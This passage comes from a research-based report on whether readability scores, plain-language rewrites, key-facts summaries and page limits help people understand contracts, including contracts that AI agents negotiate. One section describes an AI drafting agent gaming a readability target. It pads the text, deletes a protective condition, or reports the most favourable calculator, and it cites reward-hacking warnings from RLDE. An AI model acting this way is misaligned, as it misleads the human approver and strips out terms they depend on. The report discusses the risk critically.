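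The number of rules was the best predictor of mistakes. The regulations had just under five rules on average, and adding one without making the text any longer reduced the chance of a correct answer from 68.6% to 53.8%. An additional concept slowed students down more, adding about 13 seconds to an average of 132. The number of logical words predicted mistakes on its own but added little once the researchers accounted for length.

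That last result supports a limit on separate rules more than a limit on conditions. But the artificial regulations mostly joined conditions with "and" and "or", so they are weak evidence about exceptions to exceptions like those in the flour clause. Regulations with more rules also tended to have more words and more conditions, which makes the effects hard to separate. The participants were also fairly expert, since they were finance students who had taken a course on bank regulation.

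Evidence from real banks also favours counting rules rather than pages. HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren’t Necessarily More Complex* (2026) describes the later, published version of the research, which used a European Banking Authority survey that asked banks which rules cost them most. The number of rules accounted for 89% of what drove the differences in compliance costs, and length accounted for almost none. Smaller banks had more trouble with the range of concepts and definitions. The costs banks reported include complying with the rules as well as understanding them. A small firm that approves a contract without a legal department may have the same trouble with defined terms.

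Rule counts have loopholes too. When Colliard and Georg applied their method to the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, they didn't count references to other laws, because each law cites others that cite still more. If a complexity cap used the same method, a drafter could meet it by moving rules into another document and citing that document.

### What an AI drafter could do with a target score

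Becher (2019) concedes in *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible, but still legally binding* that companies could write contracts to score well without making them easier to understand. He therefore suggests that a score should be only a prerequisite. That seems sensible, because a very low score is a reason to return a 161-word sentence to its drafter, even if a high score is little proof that people can understand the agreement.

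An AI agent makes this kind of gaming easier because it can produce and score thousands of versions of a contract before anybody sees one. Even without intending to mislead the approver, an agent instructed to reach a score of 60 may make the easiest edit that does so.

Splitting the flour clause is one such edit, but padding raises the score even more. Suppose the agent leaves the original 60-word sentence alone and adds "We thank you" five times, each as a separate sentence. The score rises from 19 to about 76, although the difficult sentence is still there and the contract is longer. The padded version would exceed Connecticut's limit on the longest sentence, but the split version would not.

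Deleting a condition is more harmful. If the agent drops the last sentence from the split version, the score rises from 68 to 71. The bakery then pays an extra $50 whenever wheat is expensive and bad weather delays a consignment without warning. An owner who sees only the finished text cannot know that this protection existed.

Developers already train language models with readability formulas. *RLDE* (2026) describes a document editor trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. Part of the reward is the improvement in the Flesch score. The paper warns of reward hacking, in which the program earns the reward without doing the intended job, for example by deleting text to raise readability. The reward also includes fluency and grammar, which should discourage garbled text, but a contract can be fluent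 and grammatical even when a condition is missing.

*RephQA* (2025) applies a similar method to answers about public health. Its reward favours text close to a sixth-grade level with fewer professional terms, and the researchers use separate questions to check whether the answers remain accurate. They warn that oversimplifying medical content can remove qualifiers. In a contract, qualifiers such as "unless" and "except" often determine who pays. A contract drafter would need a similar accuracy check, with questions about what each side owes in particular situations.

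An agent can also easily try several calculators and report the most favourable result. A law can prevent this by naming one calculator, as Texas does with Microsoft Word for some consumer banking contracts, but that program's errors then become part of the legal test. Conklin and colleagues prefer to pool several formulas and calculators, which would smooth out the differences between them. Pooling would do little to prevent deliberate gaming, however, because shorter sentences improve the result on all five formulas they used.

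The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) reports that researchers who build simplification software often judge it by Flesch-Kincaid grade level, and warns that the results can be inaccurate or misleading. A company could truthfully advertise that its AI agent cuts contracts from grade 25 to grade 7, the same drop that the four full stops produced in the flour clause.

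## Does rewriting an agreement in plain language make people understand it?

Besides shortening words and sentences, a good redraft can define a term, move an exception next to the rule it limits, or bring a subject closer to its verb. Researchers test such changes by giving people different versions of the same agreement and asking what it means. Readers of the plainer version usually do somewhat better, but they still get a lot wrong.

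### Simpler contracts, stubborn mistakes

Masson and Waldron (1994), in *Comprehension of legal contracts by non-experts*, redrafted legal contracts in three steps. They first removed or replaced archaic and redundant terms, then simplified the words and sentence structure, and finally defined the legal terms or replaced them with simpler ones. Readers paraphrased the text and answered questions about it.

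Masson and Waldron tested students and clerical staff at a university on extracts from a mortgage, a property sale, a bank loan and a lease renewal. *Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best performers answered only about half of the questions correctly with the original wording and about two-thirds with the simplified wording, so simplifying removed roughly a third of their mistakes. Masson and Waldron found that simpler words and sentence structure reliably helped, but they still describe overall comprehension as very low.

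The wrong answers suggested that people were struggling with the legal concepts themselves, which sometimes contradicted what they already believed. Something similar could happen with the flour contract's plain wording, "the bakery covers the mill's losses". A bakery owner who assumes that people pay only for damage they cause may think this means only losses from the bakery's own mistakes, even if the clause also covers accidents that were nobody's fault. A drafter who knows about this belief can add "even if the bakery did nothing wrong", but first has to discover the belief, probably by trying the text on people like the owner.

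Testing readers measures their understanding more reliably than asking them whether they understand. In a 1970 study of tenants that Schwarcz and colleagues cite, about 70% thought most of their lease terms were fairly easy to understand, but only about half could answer simple questions about specific terms.

### Clauses inside clauses

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, put more of the blame on the drafting. They analysed a corpus of about 10 million words and compared contracts with nine other genres of written and spoken English. Contracts contained much more rare jargon, passive voice and unusual capitalisation. They also contained many more centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt another clause partway through:

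> The price is due on delivery. The mill may raise the price if the closing wheat price in Chicago exceeds nine dollars a bushel.

The reader has to remember "the price" through two interruptions before learning that it is due on delivery. A drafter can take the clauses out and place them one after another:

> The price is due on delivery. The mill may raise it if the wheat price exceeds nine dollars a bushel. The wheat price means the closing price in Chicago.

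In two experiments with 184 people, even experienced readers recalled and understood less when excerpts had the difficult features. Embedded clauses hurt recall more than the other features. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports typical recall of about 38% for legalese and 45% to 50% for plain English.

Both versions of an excerpt describe the same legal arrangement, so the writing must account for the gap in results between them. But people who read the plain-English version still failed to recall at least half of the content, and this comparison cannot show how much of that was due to difficult concepts. Recall is also a harder test than approval, since people can reread a contract before accepting it.

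Removing embedded clauses would do little for the flour clause with four "buts", because its conditions already follow one another.

In 2023, the same researchers gave the comprehension tasks to lawyers (105 of them, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*). The lawyers recalled about 45% of the legalese and more than 50% of the plain version. Lawyers reading legalese did about as well as non-lawyers reading plain English. A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as better written, more acceptable to clients and equally enforceable. The researchers concluded that lawyers mostly write legalese because they copy old contracts.

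Ken Adams, who wrote a style manual for contract drafters, thinks the study compared the wrong texts. In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (2023), he examines a published pair of extracts and argues that the "legalese" is far stranger than a normal contract, while the "simple" version is closer to ordinary legalese. The "legalese" extract uses the word "scienter", which he found in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence".

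If Adams is right, the measured gain could be too high or too low. An exaggerated original makes rewriting look more useful than it would be for an ordinary contract, but a skilled drafter may be able to improve understanding more than a "simple" version that still contains legalese. The criticism probably also applies to the 2022 results, since the lawyers did the same tasks as the earlier participants.

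Adams also objects to asking lawyers about enforceability, arguing that a survey adds nothing because two extracts with the same meaning should be equally enforceable. And Adams suspects that the extracts omit the phrases, such as "time of the essence", that lawyers would be most reluctant to give up because many believe they have a special legal effect.

The third paper, *Even laypeople use legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024), examines how the convoluted style gets into laws. In two experiments, 286 people wrote in a more convoluted way when asked to write an official law. In one experiment, the rate of embedded clauses was 54.6% for laws and 25.7% for the comparison texts, according to figures quoted in Adams's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*. The proposed explanation, the "magic spell hypothesis", is that unusual language marks a text as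 having special force, as it does in a spell.

Adams offers another explanation, that a writer has less freedom in a law than in a story or an explanation. A law has to specify who must do what and when, so some of the extra clauses may come from the content rather than from habit. This matters for a plain-language mandate because drafters can drop a habit without changing the rule, but not a qualification. Language models trained on existing laws and contracts could easily have picked up the same habit.

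### Homeowners who did worse with the text in front of them

Schwarcz and colleagues tested wording that American insurers use. They recruited 2,500 people who had helped buy or renew a home insurance policy, and analysed 2,440 responses. Participants read short stories about losses and judged whether a typical policy would pay.

One group of 974 people answered from what they already knew. The other 1,466 also saw the relevant passage from the 2010 HO3 form, the most common template for American home insurance. The four passages totalled only 756 words and the instructions emphasised careful reading, so the experiment removed most of the usual reasons for not reading. An answer of "probably" or "definitely" counted as correct if it was in the right direction. "Confident" means very or extremely confident.

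| Loss | Does the policy pay? | Correct without text | Correct with text | Confident without text | Confident with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake damages the house directly | No | 39% | 73% | 48% | 59% |
| An earthquake starts a fire | Yes | 62% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| A customer of a home business slips on the front path and sues | No | 48% | 64% | 35% | 46% |
| A friend slips on the front path and sues | Yes | 52% | 66% | 38% | 47% |
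| Termites the owner didn't know about make a deck collapse | No | 39% | 20% | 32% | 57% |
| A deck collapses after the owner ignores a warning about termites | No | 59% | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| A faulty switch that the owner had seen sparking causes a fire | Yes | 53% | 21% | 39% | 39% |

The text improved accuracy in three stories, reduced it in three and made no real difference in one. A simple average over the seven gives 50% correct without the text and 49% with it. That average depends on which losses the researchers chose, but 49% is still very low for people who had the answer in front of them.

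The two earthquake stories suggest what went wrong. The passage first insures against direct physical loss, then excludes losses caused by earth movement, including earthquakes. Only the last line restores cover for a fire that results from the earthquake. A reader who stops at the exclusion will correctly conclude that the policy doesn't cover a house damaged by shaking, but will wrongly conclude the same about a house burnt in the resulting fire.

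Schwarcz and colleagues call this a partial-reading or partial-understanding problem. They suspect that people read until they find an apparent answer, then stop or pay less attention. Insurance policies are particularly likely to cause this because they often grant broad cover, remove some of it with an exclusion, and then restore part of that with an exception.

The deck passage starts by covering collapses caused by hidden insect damage, but a later clause limits cover to damage caused by the collapse of a building, and the policy treats a deck as separate from a building. The insurance specialists among the researchers initially made the same mistake, until AI models flagged the later clause. The correct answer was not obvious, so this story is weaker evidence than the others. The fall in accuracy also disappears if only "definitely" counts as a correct answer.

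In the switch story, the owner had seen sparks and stopped using the switch. The policy excludes "neglect" but defines it as failing to protect property at and after the time of a loss, so this fire is covered. Readers may misunderstand the exclusion because "neglect" is a short, familiar word that already has a meaning for them, and leaving a faulty switch in the wall seems to fit that meaning. A drafter could avoid this by choosing a different term, such as "failing to limit the damage".

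Two more groups read other insurers' wording about the same fire. Taken literally, the Farmers clause excludes the loss, while the State Farm clause leaves coverage unclear. The share of readers who expected payment barely changed, from 21% with the standard form to 18% with Farmers and 19% with State Farm. Readers of the Farmers clause were somewhat more likely to expect a refusal, at 65% against 54% for the standard form. If an AI agent gave a bakery owner two drafts that differed in a similar way, the owner might well approve either one without noticing the difference.

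The partial-reading explanation fits these results well, but the researchers call it speculative. Their data cannot show whether people stopped reading or read to the end and failed to revise their first impression. Eye tracking, or interviews in which people think aloud as they read, could help distinguish the two.

### False confidence

Reading the policy made people more confident in six of the seven stories, including two in which it made them less accurate. For the deck with hidden termites, correct answers fell by about half while the share of confident readers rose from 32% to 57%. Among people who had seen the same text, confident readers were still more accurate in six stories. But an approver who feels more confident after reading an agreement may still misunderstand it.

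Easier wording may produce a similar effect. Schwarcz and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Van Boom, Desmet and Van Dam, in which people read an easier or a harder version of a car insurance policy that excluded reckless driving. Readers of the easier version found it easier to understand and expected a larger payout. Neither group was more likely to contest a refusal.

Experience with insurance did not help much either. The researchers classed people as sophisticated if they had at least a bachelor's degree and reported reading and understanding their own policies. With the policy text in front of them, these readers were not significantly more accurate in any story. Only 170 people met the definition, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Still, the result casts some doubt on the theory that experienced buyers can look after themselves, which is why some laws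 protect consumers but not businesses.

### A readability score would have missed this

Schwarcz and colleagues do not give a readability score for the HO3 form, but insurers use the form across the country, so it presumably passes in the states that set a minimum score. A single score for a passage cannot explain why 73% of readers were right about one earthquake loss and 37% about the other after reading the same passage.

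A statute could instead require tests on readers, but these could catch the problem only if they included the cases in which a later clause reverses an earlier one. An insurer that asked only about the shaken house could report that the passage nearly doubled the number of correct answers.

### When clearer wording does move readers

Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz were more optimistic in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (2017). They ran three surveys, based on the liability cover in a home insurance policy, an agreement about a bonus and an aviation insurance policy. In each survey, some people read an ambiguous clause and others read a clarified version, which moved answers in the intended direction. Many of the shifts were smaller than they had expected, which they called "admittedly disquieting", but they were reassured that a strong majority read the clearer text as intended.

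The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz compared two wordings, whereas Schwarcz and colleagues mostly compared a policy passage with no passage at all. The second study shows that a clause can have one definite meaning and still mislead most of the people who read it. It didn't test a plain rewrite of the HO3 form, so it doesn't show that rewriting would fail.

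The studies disagree more directly about ambiguity. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz concluded that people are good at noticing it. Schwarcz and colleagues gave participants a story in which a work colleague slips at a gathering that is partly social and partly business, a case the policy wording does not clearly resolve. About three-quarters of participants avoided a "definitely" answer, whether or not they had seen the wording. The story alone may have sounded uncertain enough to make them cautious, but reading the wording did not make people more aware of the ambiguity.

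Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz want courts to settle disputes over consumer contracts by surveying ordinary readers, and a clear majority is enough for that purpose. A bakery owner, however, approves the contract alone. If two-thirds of people would read a clause correctly, the owner still has a one in three chance of misreading it.

Timing may matter too. In another experiment that Schwarcz and colleagues cite, Wulf and Seizov (2023) found that simplified terms helped consumers most when they read them after a purchase. People have more reason to read an agreement when a dispute arises, and they usually need only the part that deals with it. Plain wording could therefore be quite useful to an owner disputing an invoice, even if it did little for their earlier decision to sign.

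### Does plain rewriting throw away settled meanings?

Courts gradually work out what standard phrases mean, and a drafter who replaces one cannot be sure that a court will read the new words the same way. Michelle Boardman, a scholar of insurance law, argued in 2006 that this gives insurers a reason to keep clauses that courts have already interpreted, even if customers cannot understand them.

Advocates of plain language reply that drafters can keep the few terms with a settled meaning and rewrite everything else. Joseph Kimble, one of the best known, adds in *Answering the Critics of Plain Language* (1994) that unclear legal writing itself causes enormous confusion, frustration and error. Schiess gives an estimate that fewer than 0.1% of contracts are litigated, which suggests that courts have never examined most contract wording. The estimate is weaker support for rewriting standard forms,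 because a single ruling can settle the meaning of a phrase in millions of identical policies.

Even long-used phrases may not have a settled meaning. Adams lists "indemnify and hold harmless" among the stock phrases that regularly cause disputes. An insurer may also lose a case even when the court accepts its technical reading of the wording. In *Gaunt v. John Hancock* (1947), which Schwarcz and colleagues discuss, an insurance application said that cover would begin on the day the applicant completed part of the form, if the company later approved the application. A federal appeals court accepted that an underwriter might take this to mean there was no cover without approval, but refused to hold an ordinary customer to that reading. Several states have since rejected the doctrine behind such rulings, so technical wording still protects insurers in much of the country.

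Boardman later proposed a "tested language defense" to make new wording less risky. An insurer could answer a claim of ambiguity by showing that consumers had understood the wording when it was tested on them.

The objection should matter less for many of the terms that AI agents write. If an agent drafts two hundred clauses about mishaps at one bakery, no court has interpreted any of them, so a plain version loses no settled meaning. The objection is stronger when the agent copies a standard indemnity or insurance term.

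### What a drafter can fix

Shorter sentences did little for the flour clause, but a drafter can also change its structure. The clause keeps reversing itself, much like the insurance passages. The same agreement fits in a table:

| What happened | Price per consignment |
|---|---|
| Wheat costs $9 a bushel or less | $800 |
| Wheat costs more than $9 and the flour is on time | $850 |
| Wheat costs more than $9, bad weather delays the flour and the mill sent a written warning | $850 |
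| Wheat costs more than $9, bad weather delays the flour and the mill sent no written warning | $800 |
| Wheat costs more than $9 and the flour is late for any other reason | $800 |

Each row is complete and no later sentence reverses its answer, so an owner who finds the right row can safely stop reading. The table also makes clear whether a missing warning matters when the flour arrives on time. If partial reading is the main problem, this format should help much more than the four full stops did, although the experiments described here did not test it.

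Even with a clear table, the owner has to judge whether $50 is a fair increase and notice any mishap the table leaves out. A table also works only when there are few cases. Each additional yes-or-no condition can double the number of rows, so ten independent conditions could require 1,024 rows. A drafter can combine rows that lead to the same price, but if the outcomes differ, the owner has to study them all, trust somebody else to do so, or ask for a contract with fewer conditions.

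## Do key-facts documents and page limits help people decide?

A page limit on a key-facts document caps how much the approver has to read, but the contract behind it can be any length. Legislators have required such summaries for investments, phone contracts, health insurance and home loans, and researchers have tested several of them. People usually answer questions more accurately with a well-designed summary, but there is much less evidence that they make better choices.

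### Three summaries required by law

| | EU investment document | EU telecoms summary | US health insurance summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page limit | Three A4 sides | One A4 side, or three for a bundle of services; longer if "duly justified" | Four double-sided pages |
| Smallest type | A "readable size" | 10 points, or smaller if justified | 12 points |
| Delivery | In good time before the investor commits | Before the contract is concluded, with one exception | With the application materials, or within seven business days of an application |
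| Relation to the full contract | Must be consistent with it | Becomes part of it | Gives way to it |

A page limit does little to restrict word count without a minimum type size, because a page holds over 40% more words at 10 points than at 12. None of the three laws limits the number of conditions in the summary.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014) covers packaged investments, whose value depends on assets that the investor does not buy directly. The firm that creates the product writes the document, which must use these section titles in this order:

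- What is this product?
- What are the risks and what could I get in return?
- What happens if [the firm] is unable to pay out?
- What are the costs?
- How long should I hold it and can I take money out early?
- How can I complain?
- Other relevant information

The risk section includes a summary indicator, the largest possible loss and several performance scenarios. The costs section gives a total in money and as a percentage. Some products also need a warning that they are "not simple and may be difficult to understand". This is a rather odd safeguard, because the firm can still sell people a product they may not understand, as long as the document includes the warning.

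If an investment offers so many options that their details will not fit on three sides, the document can describe the options in general terms and refer the reader elsewhere for the details.

The penalties are far larger than the $50 or $100 in the American consumer statutes. National authorities must be able to stop a firm from marketing the product and impose fines with a maximum of at least €5 million or 3% of the firm's annual turnover.

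The telecoms summary is shorter and more standardised. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2243* (2019) sets the template, with headings for services and equipment, internet speeds and remedies, price, duration and termination, features for people with disabilities, and other relevant information. Providers should avoid jargon and, with some exceptions, put the required information in the summary itself. For example, the summary can say that tariffs for additional services are available separately, so a customer who wants to know the price of an unusual call may need a second document.

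The US health summary is the longest. The federal rule, eCFR's *Summary of benefits and coverage and uniform glossary*, allows up to eight printed sides. The official template is the *Summary of Benefits and Coverage* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. It opens with questions about topics such as the deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to contribute. A long table then lists common medical events, what the patient pays for each, and any limitations or exceptions. Another part lists excluded services.

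The template leaves out the premium, which the insurer provides separately, so a buyer cannot tell from the summaries alone which of two plans is cheaper overall. People buying individual insurance may also apply before seeing the summary unless they ask for it earlier, because the insurer has up to seven business days after receiving the application to provide it.

The last page of the template has three examples: a birth that costs $12,700 in total, a year of diabetes care at $5,600 and a broken bone at $2,800. The insurer applies the plan's rules to each one and states what the patient would pay, so someone who cannot combine a deductible with a percentage charge can still see the result.

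The same format would suit the flour contract with four "buts". The owner could see that a consignment costs $800 when wheat is cheap, $850 when wheat is expensive and the flour arrives on time, and $800 when wheat is expensive and a snowstorm delays the flour without a written warning. But three examples would cover very little of a contract with two hundred clauses, and whoever picks them can make the deal look better than it is. The US government chooses the medical cases, so an insurer can't show only the ones its plan handles well. An AI agent that negotiated a contract should not have sole control over the examples either.

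### A contract that waits for the approver

European telecoms law comes closest to making approval depend on a short text. Article 102 of the 2018 telecoms directive, *Information requirements for contracts*, normally requires the provider to supply a contract summary before the contract is concluded. If objective technical reasons make that impossible, the provider must send the summary without undue delay afterwards, and the contract takes effect only when the consumer has received it and confirmed their agreement.

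The rule that a contract takes effect only after confirmation is therefore an exception to the ordinary procedure, but it could still be a useful model for AI agents. If the bakery's agent negotiated a phone contract at three in the morning, under a similar rule the deal would take effect only after the owner woke up, received a one-page summary and confirmed.

The directive does not clearly guarantee this result for agents. The owner being asleep probably doesn't count as an objective technical reason for failing to provide the summary. The provider could also send the summary to the agent before the deal and argue that the customer had received it. Similarly, the investment regulation expressly lets a seller give the document to a human who has written authority to make the investor's decisions. A legislature that wants the human approver to see the summary would need to require that explicitly.

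Investors get weaker protection than phone customers when the document comes late. If an investor contacts the seller remotely and the seller cannot provide the document in time, the seller must offer to delay the transaction. The investor can decline the delay and receive the document after committing.

Article 102 also covers small and very small businesses and non-profit organisations unless they explicitly waive it. The bakery would receive a summary of its phone contract, even though most consumer contract laws exclude the bakery. Its flour contract probably matters more to the business but comes with no summary.

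### When the summary and the contract disagree

Suppose a one-page summary says a customer can leave without paying a fee, but the full terms charge €100. The three laws would lead to different results if each applied to this contract.

Under the American health rule, the full policy's terms take precedence over the summary. The summary must include a warning that it is only a summary and that readers should consult the policy for the governing terms. Someone can read all eight sides of the summary carefully and still be bound by a term that appears only in the policy.

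Under the investment regulation, the document is pre-contractual information and must be consistent with the binding terms. The customer might still owe the €100, but could claim damages from the firm if the summary was inaccurate or inconsistent with those terms. The firm cannot use a contract clause to escape this liability. But the customer must show that relying on the document caused the loss, which is difficult for anyone who did not read it.

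Article 102 makes the information in the telecoms summary part of the contract, and it can be changed only if both sides expressly agree. The promise of a free exit is therefore a contract term even if the customer never opened the summary. The article has no rule for which prevails if the summary conflicts with the longer terms, which are also part of the contract. The customer would probably win anyway, because European consumer law resolves doubts about standard terms in the consumer's favour.

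A rule that the summary always wins would give the approver more certainty, but it would not settle every dispute. Suppose the summary of the flour contract lists a $50 price increase when wheat passes $9, and the full text cancels the increase if the flour is late. The owner would want to keep that exception and could argue that the summary merely left it out, while the mill could argue that it contradicts the summary. Any summary omits things, so a precedence rule also has to cover how omissions are treated.

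### Mortgage forms that made costs easier to find

The clearest evidence that redesigned forms can help comes from American mortgages. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested a new form for the Federal Trade Commission with 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Participants compared two hypothetical loans and answered questions about their costs. Half used the existing disclosure forms, and half used a three-page prototype with all the key costs on the first page and details on the other two. The prototype group answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% for the group using the existing forms.

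The average conceals large differences between questions:

| What people had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| The cheaper of two loans | 37% | 24% |
| Why the interest rate and the annual percentage rate can differ | 79% | 59% |
| A large final "balloon" payment | 30% | 30% |

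The largest improvement in the table is for a total that the law did not require the old forms to state. The prototype also replaced the required form's "amount financed", which many borrowers misunderstood, with a different figure, the loan amount. So the prototype benefited from better information as well as plainer wording and layout, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

The prototype helped much less with the question about why two interest measures differ, which requires some understanding of how lenders calculate them. The balloon payment result is more worrying, because three in ten people missed the payment even though the prototype highlighted it. Someone who misses this on a real loan could face a bill they cannot pay.

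Lacko and Pappalardo found that the prototype raised the score by 22 percentage points for complicated loans and 16 for simpler ones. People with good credit and people with weaker credit gained about the same. The complicated loans had features such as interest-only payments and prepayment penalties, but all had fixed rates, so the test provides little evidence about contracts whose price changes with an outside index.

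The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later commissioned a similar test of its own forms. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reports results for 858 people in 20 locations, including some who had not recently bought or refinanced a home. This test also included adjustable-rate loans. Correct answers rose from 59.3% with the old forms to 76.2% with the new ones, and the gain was similar for easier and harder loans.

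| Task | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two loan offers | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Answer questions about one offer | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Answer questions about the final terms | 42.1% | About 69%, as implied by the overall average |
| Compare an offer with the final terms | 54.9% | 69.0% |

The largest gain, roughly 27 percentage points, was on questions about the final terms, where people had done worst with the old forms. The gain was 24 points when people compared two offers, but only about 10 points when they read a single offer. A borrower can compare the same line on two standard forms, which is hard to do when documents are organised differently.

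Comparing an offer with the final terms is especially relevant to an approver who relies on an AI agent, because the agent might report a provisional deal on Monday and send a finished agreement with different terms on Friday. The loan terms changed in a similar way between the first form and the final one, and people got almost a third of the comparison questions wrong, even with forms designed for comparison. A list of every change since Monday would probably be more useful to the approver than a second summary.

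Both experiments asked people to concentrate on the forms and answer questions about them, but real borrowers often have a house to buy and a lender waiting for a signature. *Ineffective in Any Form* (*Yale Law Journal Forum*, 2013) argues that better forms cannot overcome these pressures, because confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) and distractions undermine them. Borrowers receive the final figures just before closing, when many have presumably made up their minds.

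Lacko and Pappalardo's interviews with 36 recent borrowers support part of this argument. Many had loans that cost much more than they believed, or that contained penalties they did not know about. Some seemed to learn this during the interview. Several had spent a long time comparing offers, while others had trusted a loan officer or broker to explain the terms. The bakery owner is more like the second group, since the agent both finds the deal and explains it.

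### Shorter documents, same choices

The results were much less encouraging when researchers asked people to make a decision. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) examines the summary prospectus, a two- to four-page document that American funds may send investors instead of a full prospectus, which sometimes runs to hundreds of pages.

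The researchers analysed the choices of 186 non-academic staff at Harvard. Each person divided one hypothetical $100,000 portfolio among four real share funds and another among four real bond funds. The researchers later paid each participant 0.1% of the value of one portfolio, or about $100, so participants earned slightly more if their funds did better. One group received only full prospectuses, another received only summaries, and a third received summaries and could ask for the full prospectuses, though very few did.

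The summary did not significantly change the fees people paid or the past returns of the funds they chose, nor did it make them significantly more confident. People decided faster with the summary, taking an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 31.2 minutes with the full prospectus.

With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But its estimates suggest that the summary probably did not cut total fees for the share portfolios by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The researchers excluded a large part of their original sample because of errors in the documents, but including those people did not change the results much.

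Participants made their most obvious mistakes on sales charges. Half of them knew their investment would last only one month. Over such a short period, avoiding charges for buying and selling is almost the only sensible strategy. Yet the funds they chose charged an average of 3%, two percentage points more than the cheapest choice. To justify the extra charges, those funds would have had to outperform the cheapest ones by an implausible 24 percentage points a year.

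The summary listed the charges, but people still had to work out why those charges mattered so much over one month. They were also unusually well educated, with almost all holding a college degree. The EU investment document might help more with this mistake because it must give total costs as an amount of money and explain what happens if the investor sells early. A sentence such as "If you sell after one month, charges will take $3,000" would leave the investor much less to work out.

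Fact sheets for Australian home insurance were similarly disappointing. Since 2012, insurers have had to provide a two-page fact sheet about home contents policies alongside the full disclosure statement, according to The Conversation's *The shocking truth about insurance*. In *(In)effective Disclosure*, Malbon and Oppewal (2018) tested whether these documents helped people choose. They gave 406 people the full statement, the fact sheet or both, and asked them to buy a policy from a set that could include a good, a middling and a bad offer.

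*(In)effective Disclosure*, a summary by the Financial Rights Legal Centre, which commissioned the study, reports that up to 42% of participants chose the worst offer. Someone picking at random would choose the worst of three policies a third of the time and the worst of two half the time. Because 42% is the highest result, not an average, it does not show that people generally did worse than chance. But it is a poor result for people who had the documents and the time to read them.

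Privacy notices seem no easier to improve. Ben-Shahar and Chilton, in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), asked people to reveal sensitive personal information after seeing notices in different formats. Simplified notices, including one in the style of a warning label, had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to share.

### Why the mortgage forms did better

In the mortgage tests, people mostly had to find and compare facts, whereas in the fund and insurance experiments they had to choose. These tasks differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the difference in results. A borrower who correctly identifies the cheaper loan might still pick the other one, perhaps because a friend recommended the lender. Neither mortgage test measured whether borrowers later took out better loans.

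Some agreements are easier to summarise than others. A mortgage has a few numbers that matter to almost every borrower, and a form can put them in the same place each time. Home insurance is harder because the best policy depends on what goes wrong. A fact sheet can list floods as covered, but whether a claim is paid may depend on how the insurer defines a flood. Privacy notices often contain no numbers that a reader can compare.

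Even a clear number can distract people from a more important one. Oxera's *Can effective communication empower consumers?* describes a Federal Reserve proposal to disclose the commissions that mortgage brokers earn. Research showed that consumers would focus too much on the commission and too little on the interest rate, and would end up with more expensive mortgages. The Federal Reserve did not adopt the proposal. Similarly, if a summary of the flour contract prominently displayed the fee for using the AI agent, an owner might reject a good contract to save $20.

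Beshears and colleagues discuss another fund experiment, from 2008, in which a much briefer summary that compared each fund with similar ones did make readers more sensitive to past performance. The participants rated invented funds with no money at stake, so they might behave differently with their own savings. Greater attention to past returns is also a doubtful improvement, since a fund that did well last year may not do so again.

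Agreements that AI agents negotiate individually will be harder to compare. Phone providers can all complete the same template, but the bakery may not have an offer from another mill with quite the same terms. The owner could still compare the deal with last year's contract or with the best offer the agent rejected, but each would need to be shown in the same format as the deal and assume the bakery will use the same amount of flour.

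Saving nine minutes on a contract that stays the same length is a benefit if the decision is no worse, since an owner who approves many small deals could use that time elsewhere. But a shorter summary does little to protect against a bad deal if people with the full document would have approved it too.

### Revising the summaries

Critics of the EU investment document have objected particularly to its performance scenarios. Early versions relied heavily on recent returns, so the prospects of a product that had done well could look unrealistically good. A page limit does not fix this, and may make it worse by leaving less room to explain the assumptions.

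The European Commission proposed changes to the PRIIPs regulation on 24 May 2023, and *PRIIPs v Retail Investment Strategy* sets them out alongside the existing text. By June 2024, there was a mandate to negotiate the proposal with the European Parliament, according to Better Regulation's *Article 8*. The UK inherited the regulation when it left the European Union, but has since revoked it in favour of its own regime for "consumer composite investments".

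The EU has extended the idea to household energy. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1008* (2026), issued in April, calls on national governments to adopt standard summaries for electricity and gas contracts. It sets no page limit but says the summaries should have as few pages as possible. It also says governments should test draft templates on consumers to check that they communicate the essential details. The recommendation is not binding, and it is vague about the summary's legal status, saying that the contents "may become part of the contractual terms".

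Its advice on prices that change is more useful for contingent terms than anything in the three older laws. If the price depends on an index, the summary should name the index, explain the formula, and tell customers where to follow the index and how often the price changes. It should also include examples of future bills. For the flour contract, the summary would name the Chicago wheat price and show the bakery's yearly bill at, say, $7, $9 and $11 a bushel. The owner could then judge whether the business could afford the contract in an expensive year, which is hard to work out from the price clause alone.

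## What value is lost when conditional terms are barred?

A limit on the number of conditions, unlike a summary, changes the deal itself, because the parties must drop contingent terms they would otherwise have agreed on. The value they lose depends on what those terms would have done.

Suppose an upstream town controls a dam, and its AI agent is negotiating with a downstream town's agent over how much water the dam will release in the coming season. Nobody knows how much rain will fall.

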